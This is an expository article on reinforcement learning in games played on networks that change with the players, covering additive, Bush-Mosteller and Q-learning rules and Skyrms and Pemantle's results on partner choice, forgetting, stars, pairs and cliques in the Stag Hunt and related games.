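# Learning how to act and whom to meet: reinforcement learning on networks that change with the players

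## The games, the learning rules and the network

In game-theoretic models of reinforcement learning on changing networks, players repeatedly meet in pairs, play a simple game for payoffs, and adjust both their actions and their choice of partners by trial and error. A player need not know the rules of the game or what anyone else has earned. She keeps some record of how her own choices turned out and tends to repeat those that turned out well.

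A player who does badly can therefore change either her behaviour or the people she meets. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, give the example of a bullied child, who learns either to fight better or to run away. Researchers use the models to study what happens when everyone in a group can change both behaviour and partners at once: whether they come to cooperate, whether they split into circles that no longer meet, and whether either result differs from what the same learners would reach if someone else decided who met whom.

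Brian Skyrms, a philosopher, and Robin Pemantle, a mathematician, published that paper in 2000 and called the joint evolution of strategy and network "almost completely unexplored". Earlier modellers had mostly held one of the two fixed. The standard assumption was that every player was equally likely to meet every other. Other models put players on a circle or a grid, where they played only their neighbours. This can change the outcome greatly, since cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma may survive on a circle when random encounters would eliminate them. Thomas Schelling's models of segregation fixed people's types and let them move about a board. A few models let players choose a partner, but only between their present one and a random draw from the whole population. Progress after 2000 was slow. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) cited only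 three earlier works in which reinforcement drives both strategy and network, though that count left out a separate line of work by physicists and computer scientists.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Most of this literature is based on three two-player games. Each entry in the tables below is the payoff to the player who chooses the row. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only her own choice.

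The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the numbers that Kianercy and Galstyan (2013), in *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents*, use:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does (4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 2 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would get 3 instead of 2 if they cooperated. The game has been a learning problem from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form 100 times in a row in early 1950.

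The Stag Hunt, in Skyrms and Pemantle's version:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 0.75 | 0.75 |

It takes two to catch a stag, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is *payoff dominant*, meaning that it pays both players more than the other one does. The hare equilibrium is *risk dominant*, which in a symmetric game of this size means that its action is the better bet for a player who thinks her partner equally likely to do either thing. Against such a partner stag earns 0.5 on average and hare earns 0.75. Stag becomes the better choice only when the chance of meeting another stag hunter exceeds three quarters. (At exactly three quarters the two are equal, and there is a third, mixed equilibrium in which both players hunt stag with that probability.)

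When players meet at random, stag hunters do badly unless they are already common, and the usual prediction is that hare hunting takes over. But how well stag hunters do depends on their chance of meeting each other, which can differ from their share of the group.

Hawk–dove, which also goes by the names Chicken and snowdrift, is a contest over a prize $b$ in which a lost fight costs $c$, with $c > b$. The payoffs here follow *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*:

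| | Partner plays hawk | Partner plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | $(b-c)/2$ | $b$ |
| Dove | $0$ | $b/2$ |

The best reply to a hawk is dove, and the best reply to a dove is hawk. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one player fights and the other yields, and a mixed one in which each plays hawk with probability $b/c$. The mixed equilibrium is wasteful because hawks sometimes meet. Foley and colleagues rescale the game so that a hawk gets 1 from a dove and 0 from another hawk. In one of their examples, a dove gets 0.2 from a hawk and 0.6 from another dove. In the mixed equilibrium of that example, each player chooses hawk two times in three and earns 1/3 on average. Two players who took turns being the hawk while the other played dove would average 0.6 each, but it is difficult to settle who yields.

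Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, sort the three games by two reasons for not cooperating, greed and fear. Greed applies when exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with her, and fear applies when cooperating with a defector yields a lower payoff than defecting against him. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, the Stag Hunt only fear, and hawk–dove only greed. Choosing partners should affect the two reasons differently. A stag hunter who meets only stag hunters no longer risks cooperating with a defector and so has no reason to change, whereas a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma who meets only cooperators would still get a higher payoff by defecting.

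### Learning rules

The simplest rule in use is additive reinforcement, which Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, fitted to laboratory data on bargaining, market and public-goods games. A player keeps a positive number, a weight, for each option $k$. When she chooses $k$ and receives a payoff $u$, she adds $u$ to that weight and leaves the others alone. She then chooses in proportion to the weights:

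$$w_k(t+1) = w_k(t) + u_k(t), \qquad p_k(t) = \frac{w_k(t)}{\sum_j w_j(t)}$$

Here $u_k(t)$ is the payoff if she chose $k$ in round $t$, and zero otherwise. If her weights sum to $W$, a payoff $u$ raises the probability of the option that earned it by $u(1-p_k)/(W+u)$. Since $W$ keeps growing, the same payoff changes her choice probabilities less and less. Roth and Erev saw this as an advantage because people's learning curves also tend to be steep at first and flat later. They also wanted a rule that uses only what a participant in an experiment can see, and this one needs only her own choice and payoff.

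The rule cannot handle negative payoffs, which would eventually push weights below zero and make the probabilities meaningless. Rescaling the hawk–dove payoffs avoids this. Any positive payoff reinforces the action that produced it, so a hare hunter who gets 0.75 becomes more inclined to hunt hare, even if hunting stag would have brought her 1.

Roth and Erev also considered a version with forgetting, in which all weights shrink a little every round. In the form that Foley and colleagues use,

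$$w_k(t+1) = (1-x)\,w_k(t) + u_k(t)$$

where $x$ is the forgetting rate. The total no longer grows without limit. It levels off at about the average payoff divided by $x$, so with $x = 0.001$ it settles near a thousand rounds' worth of payoffs, and from then on new experience always counts for something. With $x = 0.01$ a payoff keeps about 37% of its force after a hundred rounds; with $x = 0.5$ it has less than 1% left after seven. This whole range is realistic. Skyrms and Pemantle (2004), in *Learning to Network*, cite experimental estimates of $1-x$ that run from 0.5 to 0.99, with large differences between individuals.

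Models include forgetting because memories fade, and because the other players are learning too, so what they did long ago is a poor guide to what they will do next. But with forgetting, an option that a player doesn't choose for a while loses weight every round and gains none, so she becomes even less likely to choose it and may never try it again. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that any forgetting changes the long-run outcome when players learn whom to meet. Modellers who want to keep players from getting stuck often add errors, so that with a small probability a player ignores her weights and picks an option at random.

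The Bush–Mosteller rule, from the psychology of the 1950s, dispenses with weights and changes the probabilities directly. It measures satisfaction against an aspiration level $A$, the payoff at which a player is neither pleased nor disappointed. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, turn the payoff $r$ into a stimulus between $-1$ and 1,

$$s = \tanh[\beta(r - A)]$$

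where $\beta$ sets how sensitive the player is. The probability $p$ of the action she has just used then becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,s \ \text{ if } s \ge 0, \qquad p + p\,s \ \text{ if } s < 0$$

In a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 6, a player with $\beta = 0.2$ and $A = 1$ might start with a 0.8 probability of cooperating. If she cooperates and all her partners do too, she earns 5, the stimulus is 0.66, and her probability of cooperating rises to 0.93. If she cooperates and they all defect, she earns $-1$, the stimulus is $-0.38$, and the probability drops to about 0.50.

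Under this rule, a positive payoff can discourage a player from repeating a choice. A hare hunter who earns 0.75 starts to try other options if her aspiration is 0.9, but stays with her current choice if it is 0.5. The outcome can therefore depend on the aspiration level, which is not in the payoff table. Learning also doesn't slow down with experience, because the size of each step depends on the current probability and the latest payoff, not on the number of rounds played.

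Q-learning, which comes from computer science, stores an estimate $Q_k$ of what each option is worth. In the form that Kianercy and Galstyan use,

$$Q_k(t+1) = Q_k(t) + \alpha\,[R_k(t) - Q_k(t)]$$

where $R_k$ is the reward and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is the share of the gap that the player closes in one step. The estimate moves towards the *average* reward, while an additive weight piles up the total, so an option does not come to look better merely because a player has chosen it often. Negative rewards cause no trouble. To turn estimates into choices the player uses the Boltzmann formula

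$$p_k = \frac{e^{Q_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is the exploration rate. Suppose a player values stag at 1 and hare at 0.75. She hunts stag 56% of the time with $T = 1$, about 92% with $T = 0.1$, and almost always as $T$ approaches zero. When $T$ is very large, she chooses each about half the time.

The word "discounting" has two meanings in this literature. Skyrms and Pemantle use "discounting the past" to mean forgetting. In the more usual sense, players discount the *future* by counting a payoff tomorrow for less than the same payoff today. Some versions of Q-learning include this. In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* (2007), for instance, players maximise their total discounted expected reward. The standard form of Q-learning then replaces the target $R$ with $R + \gamma V$, where $V$ is the value of the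 best option in the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A player can have a long memory and no foresight (small $\alpha$, $\gamma = 0$) or the reverse. Kianercy and Galstyan's learners have no $\gamma$, and neither do players who use the additive rule or Bush–Mosteller, so they all respond to what has happened to them without planning ahead.

### Two pictures of a network

All these rules were made for choosing actions, but nothing in them requires the options to be actions. They can be people. Under additive reinforcement a player keeps a *tie weight* for each other player, adds to it what she earns from meeting that person, and picks partners in proportion. The chance that she picks a particular person in a given round is a *tie probability*. The network is then a table of these chances, one row per player, each row adding up to 1. With three players and equal weights it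 starts out as

| | chooses Ann | chooses Ben | chooses Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| Cleo | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

The more familiar kind of network is a graph, in which two players are either linked or not. Ezaki and Masuda, for example, place their players on a ring, and each plays with all her neighbours in every round. A graph changes by *rewiring*, in which a player cuts a link and replaces it with another.

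Skyrms and Pemantle prefer probabilities because they are more general. A graph can still emerge if learning drives the probabilities to zero or one, but the modeller doesn't have to assume one at the start. Foley and colleagues add that real social ties are seldom all or nothing, and that with weights the modeller doesn't have to fix the number of ties in advance, a choice that can affect the results. But each row of the table must add up to 1, so a player who sees more of one person must see less of the others, whereas in a graph she can simply add a link.

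The models differ in how a choice of partner leads to a meeting. Skyrms and Pemantle use *open-door visiting*, in which the person chosen always accepts and the day is long enough for every visit. If Jane, in a group of ten, visits someone and the other nine all visit Jane, she has ten meetings that day. Kianercy and Galstyan require *mutual choice*. Their formula for a player's payoff from a partner includes the product of both tie probabilities, so a tie that only one side wants yields no payoff. Galstyan, Kianercy and Allahverdyan (2011) state this condition in *Replicator Dynamics of Co-Evolving Networks*, writing that the other player must have agreed to play.

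The difference matters a great deal if partner choice is to protect cooperators. With open doors, a cooperator can stop visiting a defector but cannot stop him from visiting her. With mutual choice, she can avoid him entirely by never choosing him, but meetings are rarer. Among three players with even tie probabilities, open doors produce three visits a round, whereas under mutual choice any given pair meets only one time in four.

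In most of these models, a player uses the same mixture of actions with everyone. In Kianercy and Galstyan's model, the probability that a player picks a given partner and a given action is the tie probability times the action probability. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but it rules out a player who cooperates with her friends and defects against strangers. Foley and colleagues relax it slightly by giving each player one set of action weights for visiting and another for hosting.

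### One round, worked through

Ann, Ben and Cleo play the Stag Hunt under additive reinforcement, with open doors and no forgetting. Each player starts with a tie weight of 1 for each of the others and a weight of 1 for each action, stag and hare. For now, only visitors learn. Suppose that in the first round Ann and Ben hunt stag and Cleo hunts hare, while Ann visits Ben, Ben visits Cleo, and Cleo visits Ann.

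Ann got a payoff of 1 from her visit. Her tie weight for Ben goes from 1 to 2, so her chance of visiting him next time rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and her chance of visiting Cleo falls to 1/3. The same payoff is also added to her weight for stag, the action she used. That weight becomes 2, so she will now hunt stag with probability 2/3. Skyrms and Pemantle call this double reinforcement. Ben hunted stag with a hare hunter and got nothing, so none of his weights change, and he is as likely to visit Cleo next time as he was before. Cleo got 0.75, which raises both her chance of visiting Ann and her chance of hunting hare to 1.75/2.75, or 0.64.

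If hosts learn as well, Ben also learns from the 1 he earned by hosting Ann, so he too now has a 2/3 chance of hunting stag, and a 2/3 chance of visiting Ann. Ann gains nothing from hosting Cleo. Cleo earned 0.75 from hosting Ben on top of her 0.75 from visiting Ann, so she is again equally likely to visit either of them, and her chance of hunting hare rises to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. After one round, each stag hunter is more likely to visit the other than to visit Cleo.

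Under mutual choice, the same three decisions would have produced no meetings. Ann chose Ben, Ben chose Cleo and Cleo chose Ann, so no two players chose each other, and every weight would have stayed at 1.

### How fast each side learns

Ann's chances of visiting Ben and of playing stag rose by the same amount because both sets of weights started at 1. Had her tie weights started at 10 each, the same visit would have raised her chance of visiting Ben only from 0.50 to 0.52; had they started at 0.1, it would have raised it to 0.92. Learning is slower when the initial weights are larger, and since ties and actions have separate weights, a modeller can set the two speeds independently. A player in a larger group has more tie weights, so if each weight starts at the same value, their total is larger and she learns more slowly. To avoid this, Foley and colleagues fix each player's total initial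 tie weight at 19 and divide it among the other players, however many there are.

With forgetting, initial weights matter only in the early rounds. They fade along with all the other weights, and the total then depends on the forgetting rate and the player's recent payoffs. Kianercy and Galstyan's equations use the same learning rate for ties and actions from the beginning.

The outcome depends on how fast strategies change relative to ties, and in the Stag Hunt this ratio helps determine which equilibrium a group reaches. If strategies change much faster, players settle on their actions while they are still meeting more or less at random, and models with a fixed network are a fair approximation. If ties change much faster, the players are in effect fixed types, some hunting stag and some hare, who are learning whom to visit. Skyrms and Pemantle proved their theorems for fixed types, beginning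 with the simpler case of a single type, where every visit earns the same reward.

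## What has been proved about learning whom to meet

Even when every visit brings the same reward, so that no player has a reason to prefer one partner to another, the network usually becomes uneven. Skyrms and Pemantle called this game Making Friends. They meant it mainly as a building block, because once stag hunters and hare hunters have sorted themselves into separate groups, each group goes on playing something like Making Friends among its own members. They also thought it fairly realistic, since psychologists have found that mere familiarity makes people like each other better. Most proved results about these networks concern this game and its close relatives. Pemantle wrote in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that for models of this kind "analytic intractability is the rule rather than the exception".

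### Friends I: only the visitor learns

In the version called Friends I, a visit adds 1 to the visitor's tie weight for her host and does not change the host's weights. Ann's weights then behave like a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of a different colour for each other player. Every day Ann draws a ball at random, visits the player it represents, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour.

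Suppose Ann has only Ben and Cleo to choose from. The chance that she visits Ben, then Ben, then Cleo is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the chance of Ben, Cleo, Ben is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The probability of a sequence depends only on the number of visits to each person, not on their order. By a theorem of de Finetti, a random sequence with this property is equivalent to one in which a probability is drawn at random at the start and Ann then visits Ben with that probability each day, independently of other days. In this urn, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be drawn. In the long run, Ann may visit Ben 90% of the time, or 30%, and the chance that she visits him exactly 50% of the time is zero.

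Theorem 1 of Skyrms and Pemantle extends this to any number of players. Each row of the network table converges to a random limit, independently of the other rows, and every way of dividing a player's visits among the others is equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1). With ten players, a player therefore makes about 31% of her visits to her favourite host on average, and in about three runs out of ten some player makes more than half her visits to one person. This happened in the sample run that Skyrms and Pemantle describe. After 1,000 rounds, a tie probability is typically within about two percentage points of its limit.

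In Friends I, each player learns independently, so Ann's habit of visiting Ben does not affect whom Ben visits. Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why market shares in a new industry can settle at seemingly arbitrary levels after some early luck.

### Friends II: the host learns too

In Friends II the host enjoys the visit as much as the visitor. When Ann visits Ben, her weight for him and his weight for her both rise by 1. Since they also start out equal, each pair has a single weight $w_{ij}$. Let $W_i$ be the sum of player $i$'s weights. In any round $i$ visits $j$ with probability $w_{ij}/W_i$ and $j$ visits $i$ with probability $w_{ij}/W_j$, so on average the weight of the tie grows by

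$$w_{ij}\left(\frac{1}{W_i}+\frac{1}{W_j}\right)$$

A tie therefore grows fastest, in proportion to its size, when its two players have small totals. A player who receives few visits still makes one every day, so her ties grow proportionally faster than everyone else's. This pushes the totals towards equality. When all the totals are equal, Ann is as likely to visit Ben as he is to visit her. By Theorem 2, the table always converges to a symmetric table of this kind. The limit is random and can be arbitrarily close to any such table.

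With three players there is only one such table. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the tie probabilities of the pairs Ann–Ben, Ann–Cleo and Ben–Cleo, then $a+b = a+c = b+c = 1$ because each row must add up to 1, so all three are 1/2. If Dan joins them, the rows only require pairs with no player in common to have equal probabilities. For example, Ann must visit Ben as often as Cleo visits Dan, but both visits can happen almost always or almost never.

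With three players, visit probabilities are often far from 1/2 after 1,000 rounds. In a typical batch of ten runs, Skyrms and Pemantle saw one or two in which the probabilities were equal to two decimal places and several in which they were close. In about one run of the ten, two players nearly always visited the third, who divided her own visits between them. The rest fell in between.

The lopsided run is close to a star, and the growth formula shows why a group can stay near one for so long. Let Ann be the centre. Ben and Cleo visit her every day and she visits each of them every other day, so Ben's total grows by 1.5 a round and so does Cleo's. After $t$ rounds, the weight $w$ of the neglected tie between Ben and Cleo is growing by

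$$w\left(\frac{1}{1.5\,t}+\frac{1}{1.5\,t}\right)=\frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{w}{t}$$

per round. It therefore increases as $t^{4/3}$, while the other weights increase as $t$. The share of Ben's visits that go to Cleo does rise, but only as $t^{1/3}$. If it is 1% after a thousand rounds, it will take about a million rounds to reach 10%. Skyrms and Pemantle estimate the chance of still being within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of these states at roughly $3\epsilon t^{-1/3}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is 3 runs in 100 after a thousand rounds, and still 3 in 1,000 after a million.

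They describe this state inconsistently. Their simulation results describe a star, but their analysis describes one player whom the other two ignore, with tables in which Ben and Cleo visit only each other. Their learning rule makes the second state impossible, because an ignored Ann would still make a visit every day and so raise her host's weight for her. If she divided her visits evenly, Ben's weight for her after $t$ rounds would be at least $t/2$ and his weight for Cleo at most about $2t$, so he would visit Ann at least one time in five. The two players who ignore each other must be the outer members of the star, which also produces the exponent of one third in their estimate.

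The 2000 paper only outlines the proof of Theorem 2. The method is to treat the changing table as a noisy version of a smooth flow, find a quantity that always falls along that flow, and show that the noise eventually pushes the process away from any unstable resting point. The paper refers to a companion paper for the details, but its authors still listed that companion as "in preparation" three years later.

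Slow convergence matters less in groups of twenty or more. Such groups have so many possible limits that the first random visits almost always leave the group near one of them, and Friends II looks much like Friends I.

### Enemies

If each visit gives the visitor a payoff of −1 instead of 1, the additive rule would drive the weights below zero. Skyrms and Pemantle tried two substitutes. In one, Ann keeps a resistance for each other player, which starts at 1 and grows by 1 with every bad visit, and she chooses whom to visit with probability proportional to 1/resistance. After one visit to Ben, her resistance to him is 2 and her resistance to Cleo is 1, so her chance of visiting Ben falls from 1/2 to 1/3. She is always most likely to visit the player she has visited least. By Theorem 3, the network becomes uniform from any starting point, whether visits hurt only the visitor or the host too.

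The other substitute takes one unit of weight from the player Ann has just visited and gives it to the third player. This is the Ehrenfest urn, a physics model of heat passing between two bodies. The weights keep changing, but if Ann has 100 units to divide between Ben and Cleo, the split will seldom be more uneven than 60 to 40. So an uneven network evens out when all meetings are equally bad, whereas equally good meetings make the network uneven even if it starts out even. The usual assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else therefore fits better when meetings are bad than when they are good.

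### Forgetting makes players lock in

Forgetting has no effect on the outcome among enemies, but it changes Making Friends completely. Take Ann in Friends I with a forgetting rate of $x = 0.5$ and a weight of 1 for each of Ben and Cleo. If she visits Ben, both weights halve and his then gains 1, which leaves 1.5 for Ben and 0.5 for Cleo. Her chance of visiting Cleo is now 1/4. If she visits Ben again, it falls to 1/8. The chance that she visits Ben every day for ever is

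$$\frac12\times\frac34\times\frac78\times\frac{15}{16}\times\cdots\approx 0.289$$

The same goes for Cleo, so the probability that Ann never changes partner is about 0.58. If she does switch, one of the two will still have at least half the weight, and the chance that she visits that person forever after is at least 0.289. Because this is true after every switch, she eventually stops switching for good.

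Without forgetting, the product would be 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ⋯, which equals $1/(k+1)$ after $k$ visits and shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. So Ann would eventually visit Cleo again, however strongly she came to prefer Ben.

At lower forgetting rates such a run of luck is far less likely. Starting from an even split, the chance of never visiting Cleo again is about 0.003 with $x = 0.1$ and about $5\times10^{-26}$ with $x = 0.01$. Ann still locks in, because her tie probabilities wander away from an even split. They move in steps of about the size of $x$, and nothing in Friends I pulls them back to the middle. After roughly $1/x^2$ rounds, or ten thousand for $x = 0.01$, they are close to 0 or 1, where a permanent lock-in is no longer unlikely.

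Theorem 4 shows that with forgetting, each player in Friends I ends up visiting one fixed person for ever, while the group in Friends II breaks into pairs, whose members visit only each other, and stars, whose outer members visit only the centre. Suppose the surviving ties in Friends II form a chain, Ann–Ben–Cleo–Dan. By chance, Ben may visit only Ann for a while and Cleo only Dan, and the tie between Ben and Cleo may then fade so much that they are unlikely ever to use it again. The Ann–Ben tie can't disappear like this, because Ann visits someone every day and has no one else to visit. Any tie that a group can lose without leaving somebody alone has some chance of vanishing for good, and a network with no such ties left consists of pairs and stars. The three-player stars were unstable without forgetting because the neglected tie between the two outer players slowly recovered, but with forgetting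 that tie can die out before it recovers.

In simulations of Friends II with ten players, Skyrms and Pemantle nearly always found pairs. Stars were rare except at extreme forgetting rates.

Without forgetting, even a small fixed chance of visiting somebody at random makes the uniform network the only stable one. The same happens if the forgetting rate is much smaller than the error rate. Theorem 5 covers a fixed forgetting rate and an error rate that goes to zero. In this case, a single error can turn stars into pairs. Suppose six players form two stars of three, and an outer member of one visits an outer member of the other by mistake. Both enjoy it, so they may visit each other again and drop their old centres. Each centre then pairs with its remaining companion, which leaves three pairs. Once a group consists of pairs, a single extra link always leads back to pairs, and it takes at least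 two errors close together to produce anything else. If errors occur with a small probability $\rho$, the group therefore spends only about a fraction $\rho$ of its time in other arrangements. As $\rho$ goes to zero, only pairs remain, plus one star of three if the number of players is odd.

Sociologists and mathematicians independently found that stars form in models of gift-giving. Bonacich and Liggett (2003), in *Asymptotics of a matrix valued Markov chain arising in sociology*, model $N$ people who give gifts with probabilities that depend on earlier exchanges, again with forgetting. From almost any starting point, the group ends up in a random collection of separate stars. The outer members of a star give everything to the centre, who gives only to them. The value of a gift may differ between pairs of people, and these values affect which collections of stars can form, but Bonacich and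 Liggett can work out the full set only in the simplest cases. Liggett and Rolles (2004), in *An infinite stochastic model of social network formation*, study an infinite population in which the recipient learns. If Ann chooses Ben, Ben becomes more likely to choose Ann later. The basic equilibria still consist of stars of finite size.

### Mutual choice gives stars without forgetting

In all these models the person chosen cannot refuse. Kious and Tarrès (2016), in *Reinforcement learning in social networks*, require mutual choice instead and leave out forgetting. In each round every player picks somebody with a probability proportional to the payoff the two have shared so far, and chance decides who is available that day. Two players who pick each other and are both available meet, and each earns a fixed payoff $a_{ij}$, the affinity of the pair. If everyone is always available, the pair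 meets with probability $w_{ij}^2/(W_iW_j)$, and the weight of the tie grows on average by

$$w_{ij}\cdot\frac{a_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{W_iW_j}$$

In Friends II the corresponding growth per unit of weight depended only on the two players' totals. Here it also rises with the weight of the tie itself, so when two ties join players with similar totals, the stronger tie grows proportionally faster. This has much the same effect as forgetting. Kious and Tarrès proved that, as long as nobody drops out, the stable networks are exactly those made up of separate stars (a pair counts as the smallest star) in which all ties are equally valuable. Each such network has some chance of emerging, and if it does, the players eventually stop meeting anyone outside their star.

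They also proved that the group's expected payoff tends to rise as the players learn and always converges. For example, if three players' meetings are all worth 1 and their tie probabilities are even, each pair meets one round in four, for an average of 0.75 meetings a round. In a star, the two outer players always choose the centre and the centre always chooses one of them, so there is exactly one meeting a round.

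But the improvement can stop early. Four players in two pairs have two meetings a round, while four players in a star have only one, because the centre can meet only one person at a time. Both arrangements are stable, and which one a group reaches depends on chance. A group that reaches the star will not learn to switch to pairs. With open doors a star is less wasteful, since every visit succeeds.

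The ties in a star must all have the same value (affinity times the chance that both players are available), which is a demanding condition. If the three ties among Ann, Ben and Cleo all have different values, no stable network keeps all three players active. Kious and Tarrès show that a player can drop out, meaning that she never stops having meetings but their frequency falls to zero. Because such cases are hard to analyse, Kious and Tarrès could prove in general only that the network approaches the set of equilibria, not that it always settles on a single stable limit. A later section explains why stars are also stable under Q-learning with mutual choice.

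Van der Hofstad, Holmes and colleagues had already kept open doors but let players favour strong ties more. In their *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014), a toy model of how connections between nerve cells form, each player chooses in proportion to the tie's weight raised to a power $\alpha > 1$. With $\alpha = 2$, the chance that Ann visits Ben every day from the start is 1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × ⋯, or about 0.27, so she can lock in without forgetting anything. The paper also works through stars, triangles, circles and complete graphs, and finds abrupt changes in which networks are stable. *WARM percolation on a regular tree in the strong reinforcement regime* (2020) studies which ties survive on infinite trees. With $\alpha = 1$, its rule would be Friends II on a graph, with visits at random times. *Weakly reinforced Pólya urns on countable networks* (2020)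 cites several more results of this kind, including Holmes and Kleptsyn's 2017 proof of a conjecture from this line of work.

### Three's Company

When meetings involve two people, only pairs and stars remain. Pemantle and Skyrms studied meetings of three in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, using a game they called Three's Company. Every day each player invites two others, who always accept, and each of the three ties within the trio gains 1. Player $i$ invites $j$ and $k$ with probability proportional to $w_{ij}w_{ik}$. (Their displayed formula also includes the tie between the two guests, but their prose and later proof leave it out.) All players forget at rate $x$.

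It has been proved that, at every forgetting rate, a group of six or more will eventually break into cliques of three, four or five players who meet only one another. Six players must therefore end up as two cliques of three. They can split if, by luck, three of them invite only each other for long enough and the other three do the same, because the ties between the two halves then fade away. A group of five cannot split, since one part would have fewer than three members, too few for a trio. Inside a clique, everyone goes on inviting everyone else for ever.

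They then ran 1,000 simulations with six players at each of four forgetting rates, for up to a million rounds:

| Forgetting rate $x$ | Runs that split into two cliques of three |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 994 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

In the runs that did not split, all six players were still well connected at the end. The theorem rules out any threshold below which the group stays together, although the simulations alone would suggest one between 0.3 and 0.4.

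Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, resolve the contradiction by estimating how long the split takes. For every group size $N \ge 6$ there are positive numbers $\delta$ and $c$ such that, with probability at least $\delta$, all players are still meeting each other after

$$e^{c/x}$$

rounds. The split always comes, but the time it takes grows exponentially in $1/x$.

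The wait is so long because the evenly connected network is stable as long as the players forget nothing. A third of the new weight on the tie between Ann and Ben comes from days when somebody else invites them both, regardless of how strong their own tie is. The formulas in the proof imply that in a group of six, a tie 10% heavier than the others receives only about 4% more new weight than they do, so its lead shrinks. The group splits only if a run of luck keeps working against this pull until the old ties have faded, which takes on the order of $1/x$ rounds. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, just as Ann's chance of locking in from an even split fell from 0.289 to $5\times10^{-26}$.

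If a split is equally likely in every round, the simulation counts give a rough estimate of the average wait. It is about 200,000 rounds at $x = 0.4$, where 994 of 1,000 runs had a split, and about 76 million at $x = 0.3$, where 13 did. At one round a day, 76 million rounds would take about 200,000 years. Extending the exponential law from these two points gives around ten trillion rounds at $x = 0.2$. This is only an extrapolation, since the theorem concerns small values of $x$ and 0.3 is not small, but it makes the zero in the last row unsurprising.

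Pemantle and Skyrms turned this into a general test of whether a group that forgets could be trapped in the states that are stable without forgetting. If it could not, as in Three's Company, a group that forgets slowly can stay in such a state for an exponentially long time before it falls into a trap. They call this pseudo-trapping. The same should hold for Friends II with three players, because its only stable state without forgetting has every tie probability at 1/2, while its only traps are stars. With four or more players, however, perfect pairings are among the symmetric tables towards which the process moves even without forgetting, so a group can drift into pairs without moving against that tendency. This probably explains why Skyrms and Pemantle's ten players paired off readily at $x = 0.1$, while six players in Three's Company stayed together for a million rounds at $x = 0.2$.

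### Limits and observable time spans

A limit theorem is thus of little use for predicting what anyone will see unless we also know something about how fast the process approaches its limit. In Friends I without forgetting, the network is close to its final state after 1,000 rounds. In Friends II with three players, the final state is perfectly even, but many groups are still visibly uneven after 1,000 rounds. In Three's Company, a well-connected group of six may be certain to split eventually, yet show no sign of it in any feasible simulation.

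The slow cases may well be the realistic ones for people. Estimates for individuals vary widely, but Pemantle and Skyrms report that the best fits to pooled laboratory data give a forgetting rate below 0.01. At 0.01, a group of six would never break up in practice. They conclude that applied work should concentrate on the medium run, as Roth and Erev had done for learning in games, and that the useful result to prove is how long it lasts.

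Pemantle and Skyrms found the exact constant in the exponential law for a simpler process, in which a single proportion between 0 and 1 is drawn towards 1/2. The constant depends on the whole distribution of the random steps, not just on their average and variance, so two models with the same average behaviour can have very different waiting times. For Three's Company, they proved only that some positive constant exists and saw no way to compute it. Finding out how long six players will stay together at a particular forgetting rate therefore still requires simulation.

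The same difficulty affects the best-known result on the Stag Hunt with random meetings. Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed in 1993 that if players adopt whichever strategy currently does best but occasionally choose at random by mistake, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare as these mistakes become rare. But a population that starts out hunting stag may take a very long time to switch. With the payoffs used here, more than a quarter of the players must switch to hare by mistake in the same round. If 100 players each do so with probability 1%, the chance that enough of them switch is below $10^{-26}$ per round. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* compares such an event, with some exaggeration, to all the oxygen molecules in a room moving to one side. It also describes Glenn Ellison's variant from the same year, in which players stand in a circle and respond only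 to a few neighbours. In this variant, a small cluster of players can start a change that spreads to the rest, so the expected time does not grow with the population.

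## Stag Hunt: learning partners and strategy together

The usual prediction that hare hunting takes over depends on players meeting at random, and it can fail if stag hunters learn to find each other. Skyrms and Pemantle first worked out what happens when nobody changes strategy, then let strategies change too.

### Fixed strategies

In their Theorem 6, stag hunters and hare hunters learn whom to visit by additive reinforcement, with open doors and without forgetting or errors. Visitors and hosts both learn. In the limit, stag hunters visit only stag hunters and hare hunters visit only hare hunters.

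Suppose Ann hunts stag. She earns nothing with a hare hunter, so her tie weights for hare hunters stay at 1 forever. Her weights for other stag hunters keep growing, so her chance of choosing a hare hunter falls towards zero.

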